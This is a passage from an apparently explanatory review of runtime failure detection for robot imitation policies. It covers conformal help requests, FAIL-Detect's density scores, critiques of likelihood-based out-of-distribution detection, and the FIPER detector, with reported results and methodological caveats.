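To make the probabilities less overconfident, the system first has the model list what the user might mean. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten movements use the right-hand hole. If the model gives a 20% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" receives about 20%. If the model scored the movements directly, it would give nearly all the probability to the right-hand hole.

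In a test with 20 ambiguous instructions, a physical robot had to place a cup in one of two bins. An earlier system without calibration carried out a wrong movement in 40% of trials, and the new system did so in 10%. Success rose from 50% to 65%, and to 80% after retraining on the corrections. A person had to intervene for 6% of the steps, compared with 16% with EnsembleDAgger and 10% when the person watched and decided when to step in.

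These tests favored the method because the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions. The guarantee also depends on the simulator predicting outcomes correctly and on the descriptions being accurate. If the block would not end up in the predicted hole, covering what a user might mean is of little use.

### Help requests during a movement

Vision-language-action models generate actions rather than choosing them from a short list. Some output a long series of tokens that software decodes into motor commands, and errors can build up gradually across the series. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small classifier to decide when to request help, using four measures of uncertainty for each token, including the entropy of the model's probabilities. For training, a person labeled a step as needing help if the robot's action did not advance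 the task.

They compared this classifier with a conformal threshold on entropy alone, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. On familiar tasks, the threshold met this target by catching 82% of those steps, but only 32% of its alarms were correct. The classifier caught 78% of the steps, and 80% of its alarms were correct.

When the researchers moved objects or introduced new ones, the classifier's recall fell to 43%, meaning it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The threshold's recall fell to 75%. The classifier's alarms were still more often correct, at 73% compared with 45% for the threshold. The labels are also subjective, since people can disagree about whether a movement advances a task.

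Two later methods predict the distance between the robot's action and an expert's, a closer measure of action deviation than entropy. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses conformal prediction to put an upper bound on this distance for a sampled action. The robot samples several actions and takes the one with the lowest bound. Under the calibration conditions, the guarantee holds for an individual sampled action, but it doesn't ensure the same coverage for the action the robot takes.

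Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the predicted distance to decide when to ask an expert for help, and calibrate the threshold on task success. For each candidate threshold, they run complete tasks with the expert on call and count the failures. They keep the threshold only if so few failures would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were the highest the user accepts. If that rate is 20%, for example, the chance of no failures in 20 runs is 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%. They make the test stricter when they try more thresholds, and from those that pass, they choose the one that results in the fewest requests for help.

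The robot reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and simulated task group, and missed the other by about one percentage point. With the model π0-FAST, the average results were:

| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Decisions made by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the image is unfamiliar | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When its action probabilities have high entropy | 70.2% | 59.1% |
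| When the predicted distance from the expert is large | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Predicted distance therefore worked better than input novelty or action uncertainty, and it needed fewer requests. But the expert, another trained policy, made half the decisions, and the gain was nine percentage points. On the longest tasks, the expert made two thirds of the decisions, and success rose only from 34% to 43%.

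The expert's corrections are added to a memory of demonstrations that the robot consults. Over several rounds, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often. Each update changes how the robot acts, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds, and Liu and colleagues must recalibrate it on new runs.

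## FAIL-Detect: density scores with a calibrated alarm

Liu and colleagues chose their threshold by running whole tasks and counting the failures, but failures are harder to learn from when they take many forms. When Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to put a square nut on a peg, it sometimes dropped the nut, left it tilted on the peg, or failed to pick it up. A detector trained on some of these failures might not recognize the others, so Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successes. It gives each moment of a run a single score and raises an alarm if the score goes above a limit that changes during the run.

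### Turning an observation into noise

The most successful score, logpZO, depends only on what the robot observes. An observation covers the last two time steps and combines embeddings of the camera images with the state of the robot's joints and grippers. It contains 274 numbers in most of the simulated tasks and 6,732 in the larger of two tasks on a real robot.

Training uses a technique called flow matching. For each observation O in the demonstrations, the computer draws a noise vector Z of the same size, whose entries are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then picks a point O + s(Z − O), a fraction s of the way along the straight line from O to Z. A network f receives this point and s, and learns to predict Z − O, the step from the observation to the noise. Engineers normally use such networks to generate data by starting from noise and following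 the predictions backward.

logpZO goes the other way. For a new observation O, it computes the noise estimate O + f(O, 0) in one step and takes the squared length, which is the sum of the squared entries. Long vectors have a low density under the bell curve, so a high score means that the observation doesn't lead to plausible noise. Suppose that observations had only two entries. For a familiar observation (2, −1), the network might output (−1.9, 1.3), which gives the estimate (0.1, 0.3) and a score of 0.1. For an unfamiliar one, (6, −1), it might output (−3, 1.5), which gives (3, 0.5) and a score of 9.25.

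Xu and colleagues expect the estimates for familiar observations to look like random draws from the bell curve, but a single step should give shorter vectors. If training pairs each observation with independent noise, as flow matching usually does, the point at s = 0 carries no information about Z. The best prediction of Z is then its mean, zero, so the estimate should be close to zero. At slightly larger s, a point that lies away from the training data can only have got there through large noise, so the network learns to associate such points with long noise vectors. This may be why unfamiliar observations score high, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one will.

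An older score, logpO, uses the same network to estimate the density of the observation itself. To do this, it must correct for how much the map stretches or squeezes space along the whole path. This correction is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and logpZO omits it.

logpZO measures input novelty and ignores the action. If an imitator makes a strange movement in a familiar scene, its score stays normal until the movement leads to an unfamiliar scene.

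### A limit that changes during the run

Even a successful run may score higher at some moments, such as when a gripper closes. A fixed limit high enough for those moments would be too lenient for the rest of the run.

To set a changing limit, the engineer collects successful runs of the trained policy and splits them into two groups. The first group provides the mean score μ_t at each time step t and a spread w_t. In the simulated tasks, w_t is the largest distance from the mean at that step, after the method leaves out the most unusual runs. For each run in the second group, the engineer computes D, the largest value of (score − μ_t)/w_t at any step. The conformal threshold for these values, h, sets the width of the band, and the alarm goes off at step t if the score exceeds μ_t + h·w_t. (An appendix prints the subtraction the other way round, which would calibrate the band on unusually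 low scores. This is probably a misprint.)

Suppose the mean score is 10 at the start of a run and 30 when the gripper closes, with spreads of 2 and 10. A calibration run that scores 13 and 45 at these two moments is 1.5 spreads above the mean at both, so its D is 1.5. If h is 1.8, the limits are 13.6 and 48. A score of 40 then triggers the alarm at the start but not when the gripper closes.

Calibration uses only the worst moment of each run, so the error rate applies to whole runs. Xu and colleagues set this rate at 5%, so at most 5% of successful runs similar to the calibration runs should ever cross the limit.

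### Nine scores on six tasks

The four simulated tasks were to put the nut on the peg, put a can in a bin, assemble a frame and pass a hammer from one robot arm to another. The researchers also tested each task with the camera raised 10 cm partway through, as if someone had bumped it. A real two-armed robot had to fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table, or set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. The changes on the real robot were a person pulling on the half-folded towel, a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and a green cleaning towel where the demonstrations had used white and gray ones.

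The comparison covered nine scores. The first six in the table require training a network, and the other three, which the paper calls post-hoc, do not.

| Score | Input | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | The noise estimate is long |
| logpO | Observation | The observation has a low estimated density |
| NatPN | Observation | A learned model of 64 clusters is uncertain |
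| DER | Observation and action | A learned model of the action is uncertain |
| RND | Observation and action | A trained network fails to match a fixed random one |
| CFM | Observation | The path from observation to noise is curved |
| SPARC | Action | The planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | Action | Successive plans disagree |
| PCA-kmeans | Observation | The observation is far from 64 cluster centers |

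With the best FAIL-Detect score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because an engineer would not know beforehand which score would be best.

The simulations covered eight settings with two measures of accuracy each, giving 16 comparisons. logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 comparisons and came first in nine or ten (the paper gives both numbers). RND was in the top three in ten and came first in two. On the real robot, logpZO was in the top three in nine of 12 comparisons and came first in seven.

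The second measure, weighted accuracy, favors detectors that raise many alarms. It weights recall by the share of runs that succeed, and the true negative rate by the share that fail. The simulated robot succeeded in 98% of the ordinary can runs, so a detector that flagged every run would score 0.98. logpZO did especially well on this measure, while RND better combined good recall with few false alarms. RND may therefore be the better choice in some of these tasks for an operator who has to respond to each alarm.

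The learned scores did not always perform best. STAC, which samples 256 possible plans at each step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones, came first in four of the 16 simulated comparisons. On the real robot, PCA-kmeans came first in one of the 12 comparisons and was often among the fastest to raise an alarm. The post-hoc scores did better under changed conditions than under familiar ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because failing runs then differ more visibly from successful ones, for example by being jerky.

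STAC was too slow for the real robot, taking 1.45 seconds per step compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. In nearly all the simulated settings, its alarms also came later than the average successful run took to finish, partly because its threshold was fixed. When the researchers gave STAC a changing threshold, its average alarm on the ordinary peg task moved from step 352 to step 119, and weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76. Alarms came earlier in all eight settings, but weighted accuracy fell in three of them, including a drop from 0.72 to 0.46 on the hammer task with the bumped camera.

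logpZO was among the three fastest scores in seven of the eight simulated settings. In the examples that the paper illustrates, its alarm went off when the nut slipped from the gripper, when both arms dropped the hammer or when a fold failed. This is early enough to stop the robot from carrying on, but too late to prevent the drop.

### What successful runs can calibrate

The calibration runs are the imitator's own successes, not human demonstrations, so the band describes how those successes usually score. If the imitator regularly succeeds in a way no person would, those runs widen the band, and similar behavior will not trigger the alarm.

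Because the calibration runs are all successes, the 5% limit does not cover recall. An engineer could bound the share of missed failures by applying the same counting to failed runs, but the bound would hold only for failures like the ones recorded.

The real-robot experiments also had too few successful runs to support the stated false-alarm rate. A 5% limit needs at least 19 calibration scores, but in five of the eight real-robot configurations Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 to set the width of the band. With 12, even using the highest score as the threshold gives an average false-alarm rate of one in 13, or 7.7%, and about a 7% chance that the true rate exceeds 20%. Small samples also make the false-alarm rate hard to adjust. When the researchers varied the target rate between 1% and 10%, the real-robot results changed little because many of those rates correspond to the same calibration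 score.

The guarantee no longer applies when conditions change. In simulation, bands calibrated on ordinary runs still worked well after the camera bump. On the real robot, with the crumpled towel or the green one, many scores flagged most of the successful runs, sometimes nearly all of them. Calibrating on successful runs from the new condition helped, but someone must anticipate that condition and collect those runs. An engineer who can do that could also collect demonstrations there and retrain the robot.

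Xu and colleagues observe that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. If the aim is to detect departures from the demonstrators' behavior, some of the alarms counted as false were probably correct.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

logpZO and logpO both rely on the idea that familiar data has a high density. Before 2018, many researchers thought that a good generative model would therefore be a good novelty detector. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can go badly wrong. They trained Glow, a model that computes the exact density of an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers.

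The house numbers got the higher likelihood, averaging 2.39 bits per dimension compared with 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). Over an image's 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number was roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that flagged images with low likelihood would have flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

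Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, so the effect did not occur in reverse. Images of a single flat color had a higher likelihood than either set, at 0.59 bits per dimension. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, is the same kind of score.

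Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to variance. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution, where density is high. Making images grayer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

This can happen even in one dimension. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the foreign data has mean 0 and variance 0.25. The average log density is −1.42 for the training data and −1.04 for the foreign data, so the foreign data looks more likely to the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) explain such results in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* by splitting the average into two penalties, one for the mismatch between the data and the model and one for the data's entropy, or how varied it is. Compared with the training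 data, the foreign data's average is 0.32 lower because of the mismatch but 0.69 higher because the data is less varied.

### Dense but atypical

In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), much of the same team proposed that samples may almost never fall where a distribution is densest. For example, if 100 independent numbers are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the list with the highest density is 100 zeros. It is e⁵⁰ times as dense as a list whose squares add up to 100, which is the average total. But there is so little space near the center that samples hardly ever land there. The squares usually add up to between 72 and 128, and the total falls below 50 only about once in 100,000 draws.

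They therefore tested whether the average log-likelihood of a batch of images was too far above or below the training average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images, all batches of ten, and about 1% of batches of CIFAR-10 photographs. This is a large improvement, but a robot that needs ten independent observations to raise an alarm may raise it too late.

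The test also had clear failures. When the team trained Glow on faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had almost exactly the same likelihoods as new faces, so no threshold could separate the two. When they trained another model on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of letters.

These papers also contain evidence about the part of the likelihood that logpZO uses. Glow maps an image to a noise vector, and its log-likelihood is the log density of that vector plus a correction for how the map stretches space. In the 2018 experiment, the noise vectors for house numbers were correctly rated slightly less likely than those for CIFAR-10, but the correction reversed the order. Leaving out the correction, as logpZO does, would have helped in this case. However, a Glow whose correction was the same for every image still gave house numbers the higher likelihood. In that model, their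 noise vectors were shorter than those of the familiar photographs.

The 2019 paper tested a detector based on length, which flags batches whose noise vectors are unusually long or short. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 9% of batches of two house-number images and 35% of batches of 25. With Glow trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged no batches of handwritten digits but at least 96% of batches of letters. The length of a noise vector can therefore be an excellent signal for one kind of foreign image and useless for another. These results may not carry over to robots, because logpZO works on embeddings and takes a single step, but they are a reason to test logpZO on each expected change.

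Researchers still disagree about the cause of the failures. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn correlations between neighboring pixels, which are much the same in all kinds of images. Embeddings avoid some of this problem, but Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on what the cameras showed.

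*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the problem to models that cannot represent the true distribution. For instance, if the training data forms two narrow clumps at −1 and +1, the best-fitting single bell curve peaks at 0, where there is no data.

### The wrong question

Better density models would not solve the whole problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the probability that an input x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), where p(x) is its density in the familiar data. A model of the familiar data estimates only the denominator.

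In their simplest example, familiar data comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and foreign data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The detector scores each point by its density under a third bell curve, whose mean the engineer can choose. A perfect model of the familiar data has mean 0, and it gives a random foreign point a lower density than a random familiar point 86% of the time. If the engineer moves the mean far to the left, the model fits the familiar data badly, but the figure rises to 92%. This is because the density now falls steadily from left to right across the data, and the foreign data happens to lie on the right.

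Density also depends on the units of measurement, as *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* explains. Suppose a robot's distance from a wall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 meter, so every distance has the same density. If the engineer records the square of the distance instead, a distance of 0.1 meters has nine times the density of 0.9 meters, although nothing about the robot has changed.

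Testing for typicality involves a similar choice about which feature to test. The list of 100 zeros has an extremely unusual squared length but exactly the average one would expect. Li and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to test one feature rather than the other.

Most of their paper concerns detectors built on classifiers. These usually check whether an input's embedding is far from the training embeddings or whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. Either check can be wrong about whether the input is foreign. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance score on its embeddings ranked a dog as more foreign than a familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

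Uncertainty did no better in general. In tests of 14 image classifiers on three sets of foreign images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones on average. The classifiers were often less confident about familiar images that showed several objects than about foreign ones, because more than one label was correct.

Even a detector trained on both familiar and foreign examples, which would be impossible in practice, made errors when given only the embeddings. These errors decreased slowly as models got larger. Selecting the most informative directions in the embeddings improved the distance score by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of foreign images were often bad for another.

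Their criticism also applies to the kind of score Diff-DAgger uses, which measures how well a model removes noise. An image generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures it had not been trained on, so its loss was a very poor way to detect them. The loss worked reasonably well for detecting photographs of plants and animals from another collection.

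### What familiar data alone can teach

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 paper on when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar data from familiar data alone. Detection is defined as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

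If any combination of familiar and foreign observations is possible, detection is not learnable, because the two can overlap. Suppose 1% of a robot's familiar observations show a wet table. If nearly all foreign observations also show one, it may be best to flag wet tables, but if no foreign observations do, it is best to let wet tables pass. The training data is identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

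Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and foreign data never overlap, for instance when the detectors under consideration have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many inputs. Limited complexity normally makes an ordinary classifier learnable, but here the training data does not show where the familiar region ends. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

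Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove the related result that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which foreign data matters. The foreign data might consist of exactly the inputs that a detector treats as familiar. Zhang et al. attribute the likelihood failures to errors in the models' density estimates and question the explanation based on typicality.

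### The case for detectors

Defenders of detection can reply that these theorems cover far more situations than any one robot will meet. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results. If there are only finitely many familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can come close to the best performance on familiar data and on every relevant kind of foreign data at once. This condition favors cases where foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different detectors and that no one detector should be expected to work everywhere.

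Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detection works reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory. Several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can depend on the case, rather than one amount having to be enough for every case. This helps, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies may not know when there is enough data.

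*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) offers a milder interpretation of the likelihood results. It presents a more general version of the typicality test that works well on the earlier benchmarks, and it concludes that the failure of simple likelihood tests does not by itself show that the models are badly calibrated. A detector may perform poorly because it uses the wrong summary statistic from a good model.

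A further defense of FAIL-Detect is that Xu and colleagues scored it on whether the robot failed, not on whether the observation was foreign. A balanced accuracy of about 75% is evidence that its scores are useful on those tasks, whatever their weaknesses elsewhere. The robot also has fixed cameras and one job, so the range of foreign observations is much narrower than in the theorems. This defense applies only to the handful of changes that were tested.

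Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a model should detect a change or cope with it. A cleaning robot should ideally wipe up a spill as readily with a green towel as with a white one, and an alarm about the color would be a nuisance. But choosing to cope with a change can also hide a dangerous one. The CoinRun results suggested that a score computed from a policy's embeddings can't detect a detail the embeddings omit, even if a person would react to it. For example, if the embeddings omitted a child's hand under the towel, the robot would keep wiping and its score would stay normal, while any of its demonstrators would have stopped.

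## FIPER: combining unfamiliar inputs with uncertain actions

logpZO, the best score in FAIL-Detect, measures how unfamiliar an observation is and ignores what the robot is about to do. FIPER, short for Failure Prediction at Runtime, also checks the robot's planned movements, and it raises an alarm only if the view is unfamiliar and the plans are uncertain at the same time. Ralf Römer and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*.

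### Four combinations of input and action

An input can be familiar or novel, and the imitator's action can be sound (one the demonstrators might take) or faulty. The table gives an example of each combination for a robot arm that stacks blocks. The last two columns show how a novelty score and an action-uncertainty score would typically respond.

| Input | Action | Example | Input novelty | Action uncertainty |
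|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Sound | The robot stacks a block of the usual size | Low | Low |
| Novel | Sound | The block is larger than any in the demonstrations, and the robot stacks it anyway | High | Low |
| Familiar | Faulty | The block is the usual size, but the planned grips are scattered and the gripper closes on air | Low | High |
| Novel | Faulty | The block is larger, the planned grips are scattered, and the robot knocks it over | High | High |

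A novelty alarm is wrong in the two middle rows, because it interrupts the robot that is coping and misses the one that is failing. Action uncertainty separates the rows correctly, but only because the faulty actions in this table are uncertain. If a robot confidently sets a familiar block down in the wrong place, both scores stay low and neither detector raises an alarm. If the block is unfamiliar, only the novelty score rises, much as in Tang and Zhi's test with the moved box. Sound actions can also be uncertain, if the demonstrators gripped the block in many different ways.

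The middle rows are common in practice. In PushT, one of FIPER's test tasks, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped piece onto a target. The policy failed in 60% of rollouts with the ordinary piece and succeeded in 29% of rollouts with pieces of other shapes and sizes.

### Comparing successive plans

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of failure in how a robot's plans change. Many current robot imitators plan a short series of movements (an action chunk), carry out the first few and then plan again. In PushT, the policy plans 16 movements and carries out the first eight. The last eight movements of one plan therefore cover the same moments as the first eight of the next, and the two should roughly agree if the policy is working properly.

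Two single plans can differ by chance, so the method, called STAC, samples a batch of plans each time. It measures how far the distribution of the overlapping movements shifts from one batch to the next and adds up these shifts over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from the final totals of successful runs.

For example, suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the shift is the sum of the absolute differences in probability (STAC uses other distance measures). If 90% of the plans go left, then 90% go right, and they keep alternating, each change adds 1.6, so the total after four changes is 6.4. If the plans are split evenly at first and then all go left, the total reaches 1 and stays there.

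Even that single shift can look suspicious, although the robot is right to choose a side. The Munich team blames this for STAC's poor results in their own tests, where it caught only 9%, 35% and 49% of failures in three simulated tasks that the robot could do in several ways.

STAC did much better in some of Agia and colleagues' tests. In one, two simulated robots had to close a box whose size and proportions differed from those in training. They succeeded in 41% of runs. STAC caught 99% of the failures and wrongly flagged 7% of the successes. Three scores that compared embeddings with those from successful runs caught every failure but also flagged every success. But in PushT, a score of this kind performed well, so novelty happened to coincide with failure there.

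A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by stalling or drifting off, and STAC caught only 44% of these failures. Agia and colleagues therefore paired it with a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, Sentinel, stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm, and it caught 93% of these failures. The vision-language model is much slower than STAC, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay may be acceptable when a robot has stalled, but it is too long when a robot is about to hit something.

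### Random network distillation

FIPER's check on the input uses random network distillation, which researchers first developed to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of arbitrary numbers. Engineers then train a second network to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful runs. The novelty score is the distance between the two networks' outputs. It should be small for observations like those in training, but it can be larger for others because the second network was not trained to match the first on them.

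Suppose each network outputs two numbers. For a familiar observation, the fixed network outputs (0.8, −0.3) and the trained one outputs (0.7, −0.3), so the score is 0.1. For an unfamiliar observation, they output (−0.5, 1.2) and (0.4, 0), so the score is 1.5. The outputs for an unfamiliar observation could also be close by chance, so a low score does not prove that an observation is familiar.

Both networks receive the embeddings that the policy computes from its camera images. The Munich team found that this worked much better than raw images, probably because the embeddings leave out visual details that don't matter to the policy. Using embeddings also made it possible to train on only 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one. But, as in CoinRun, the score can't respond to a detail that the embeddings omit.

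### Why entropy works where variance misleads

FIPER checks the action with action-chunk entropy, which measures how scattered the robot's plans are. The policy generates between 30 and 256 plans, depending on the task, from the same observation. For each future moment, the method divides the possible gripper positions into cells and finds the share p of plans in each cell. The entropy at that moment is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the cells, and the score is the sum of the entropies for all the moments in the plan.

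Suppose an obstacle 16 cm wide stands straight ahead of the robot, and the cells are 2 cm wide. The table compares three batches of 32 plans by their sideways position when they reach the obstacle.

| Planned positions | Variance (cm²) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 plans 10 cm to the left, 16 plans 10 cm to the right | 100 | 1 |
| Four plans in each of eight cells, from 8 cm left to 8 cm right | 21 | 3 |
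| All 32 plans straight ahead | 0 | 0 |

Every plan in the first batch avoids the obstacle and every plan in the second hits it, yet the variance of the second batch is only about a fifth as large. A variance limit low enough to flag the second batch would also flag the first. Entropy is correctly higher for the second batch, because it depends on how many cells the plans occupy and how evenly, not on the distance between the cells. Neither measure flags the third batch, in which the robot is confidently heading for the obstacle.

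Entropy still mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If demonstrators had eight equally good ways to grip a cup, a perfect imitator's plans would also have an entropy of 3 bits. The FIPER paper acknowledges that this could raise the threshold and lower recall.

Treating each moment separately keeps the number of plans needed manageable, since a histogram over whole plans would have far too many cells. But it loses information, because the score is the same whether half the plans stay on the left and half on the right, or all of them swap sides halfway along.

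### Windows and thresholds

A robot can often recover from a brief surprise, so FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps. When the Munich team compared this with two alternatives, a detector that used only the current step raised false alarms in most successful runs. One that added up scores from the start of the run was accurate but slow, and the team concluded that it detected failures mainly because failed runs last longer.

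They tried windows of up to 50 steps and chose 25 for one score and 50 for the other. But PushT runs last at most 38 steps, and runs of a chair-pushing task last at most 22. The 50-step window therefore covers the whole run in both tasks, which makes its score the same kind of running total that the team had criticized. A threshold that changes during the run partly offsets this problem, because it compares each total with the totals of successful runs at the same step.

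The team tested three types of threshold. Two are conformal: a constant limit, and a band that changes during the run, like the one in FAIL-Detect. The third, which they call time-varying, is set separately for each step so that a chosen share of the successful runs' scores at that step, from 90% to 99%, lies below it. FIPER uses the time-varying threshold.

### Results on five tasks

In the three simulated tasks, a robot pushed two blocks into boxes of matching colors, placed a block on a target area, or pushed the T. In the two real ones, it folded a rope into a pretzel shape or pushed a chair under a table. To cause more failures, the researchers varied the sizes of the blocks, the shape of the T and the starting positions of the rope and chair. In some runs they also twisted the rope, which made it spring back after the robot put it down, something no camera could have shown at the start.

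The FIPER paper compares the full method with four earlier detectors and with each of its two checks alone. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over ten threshold settings.

| Task | Test rollouts | Best earlier detector | Novelty check alone | Entropy check alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 0.67 (logpZO) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 800 | 0.75 (PCA-kmeans) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
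| PushT | 300 | 0.71 (STAC) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.67 (STAC) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 0.92 (logpZO) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.69 (logpZO) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

FIPER had the highest average, but it scored slightly below logpZO on sorting and PCA-kmeans on stacking, and it tied with STAC on PushT. No earlier detector was reliable across all five tasks. PCA-kmeans, for instance, flagged every run of the chair task immediately.

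Adding the novelty check to the entropy check made almost no difference in simulation, where FIPER and the entropy check alone both average 0.70. The improvement comes from the two real tasks, each with only ten successes and ten failures. On the chair task, the entropy check alone wrongly flagged 40% of the successes and FIPER flagged 7%. This difference of about three runs is weak evidence that an imitator needs both checks.

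The team also introduced timestep-wise accuracy, a measure that gives less credit for later detections of a failure. A failure flagged halfway through the maximum run length counts as half a detection. FIPER again had the best average, at 0.65, ahead of the entropy check alone at 0.63 and logpZO at 0.60. But it came first only on the chair task. STAC beat it on PushT by 0.58 to 0.55, and the entropy check beat it on the pretzel task by 0.75 to 0.68. Waiting for the second signal delays FIPER's alarms, and each check raised alarms earlier on average when used alone.

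Other researchers have since used FIPER as a baseline. In real-robot tests in *RAFAIL* (2026), several of the baselines had difficulty balancing failure detection against false alarms consistently across tasks.

### Both signals or either

The Munich team also tried raising an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold, as Sentinel does with its two detectors. The results depended heavily on the type of threshold.

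| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Time-varying | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Both scores | Conformal constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either score | Time-varying | 100% | 5% |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 18% |
| Either score | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% |

The paper cites the 91% as evidence that failures come with unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions at the same time. But the time-varying limits are so low that 95% of successful runs exceeded at least one at some point, and 35% exceeded both at once. Requiring both scores to exceed their limits mainly compensates for limits that would be useless separately. With the constant limits, at least one score exceeded its limit in 93% of failures, but both did so at once in only 59%. The joint rule therefore missed about a third of all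 failures because only one score was over its limit at a time.

The joint rule catches many of the failures in the third row of the first table, where the robot acts badly on a familiar input. In principle it should miss them all, but a mistake soon produces an unfamiliar scene. About 90 of the 198 failures in the PushT tests began with the ordinary piece, and FIPER flagged 98% of all the failures, so it must have caught most of those 90, although it also flagged more than half of the successes. The novelty score may often be responding to the results of a mistake, in which case the joint rule cannot flag the failure until the mistake has changed the scene.

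The team recommends using the either-score rule with the constant threshold when failures could injure people or damage expensive equipment. This rule could catch a robot that is confident in an unfamiliar scene, but it can't catch a confident error in a familiar one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The FIPER paper proves that the joint rule has at most a chosen probability of flagging a new successful run, provided the run resembles the calibration runs. A joint alarm requires both scores to exceed their limits, so it can't be more common than an alarm from either score alone. The false-alarm guarantee applies to both conformal thresholds but not to the time-varying one, which produced the best results.

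The time-varying threshold allows a certain share of successful runs to exceed it at each step, and different runs may exceed it at different steps. If 10% independently exceeded it at each of 20 steps, 88% would exceed it at least once. Real scores change gradually, so the actual figure would be lower, but the method does not bound it.

Even the conformal thresholds flagged 13–16% of successful runs, although the targets ranged from 1% to 10%. The main reason is probably that many test runs took place under changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also trained the novelty check on the same runs they used for calibration. Scores on training data tend to be unusually low, which would make the threshold too low for new runs.

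The choice of settings is another weakness. The team picked the windows and threshold type that gave the highest timestep-wise accuracy across the five tasks. They did this for every method, but FIPER has two windows to adjust and each rival has only one. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, reran the published code and confirmed that this choice used the test rollouts. When they chose the settings on half of the test rollouts and measured accuracy on the other half, FIPER's timestep-wise accuracy fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on the pretzel task, while its balanced accuracy barely changed.

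### A detector that only counts steps

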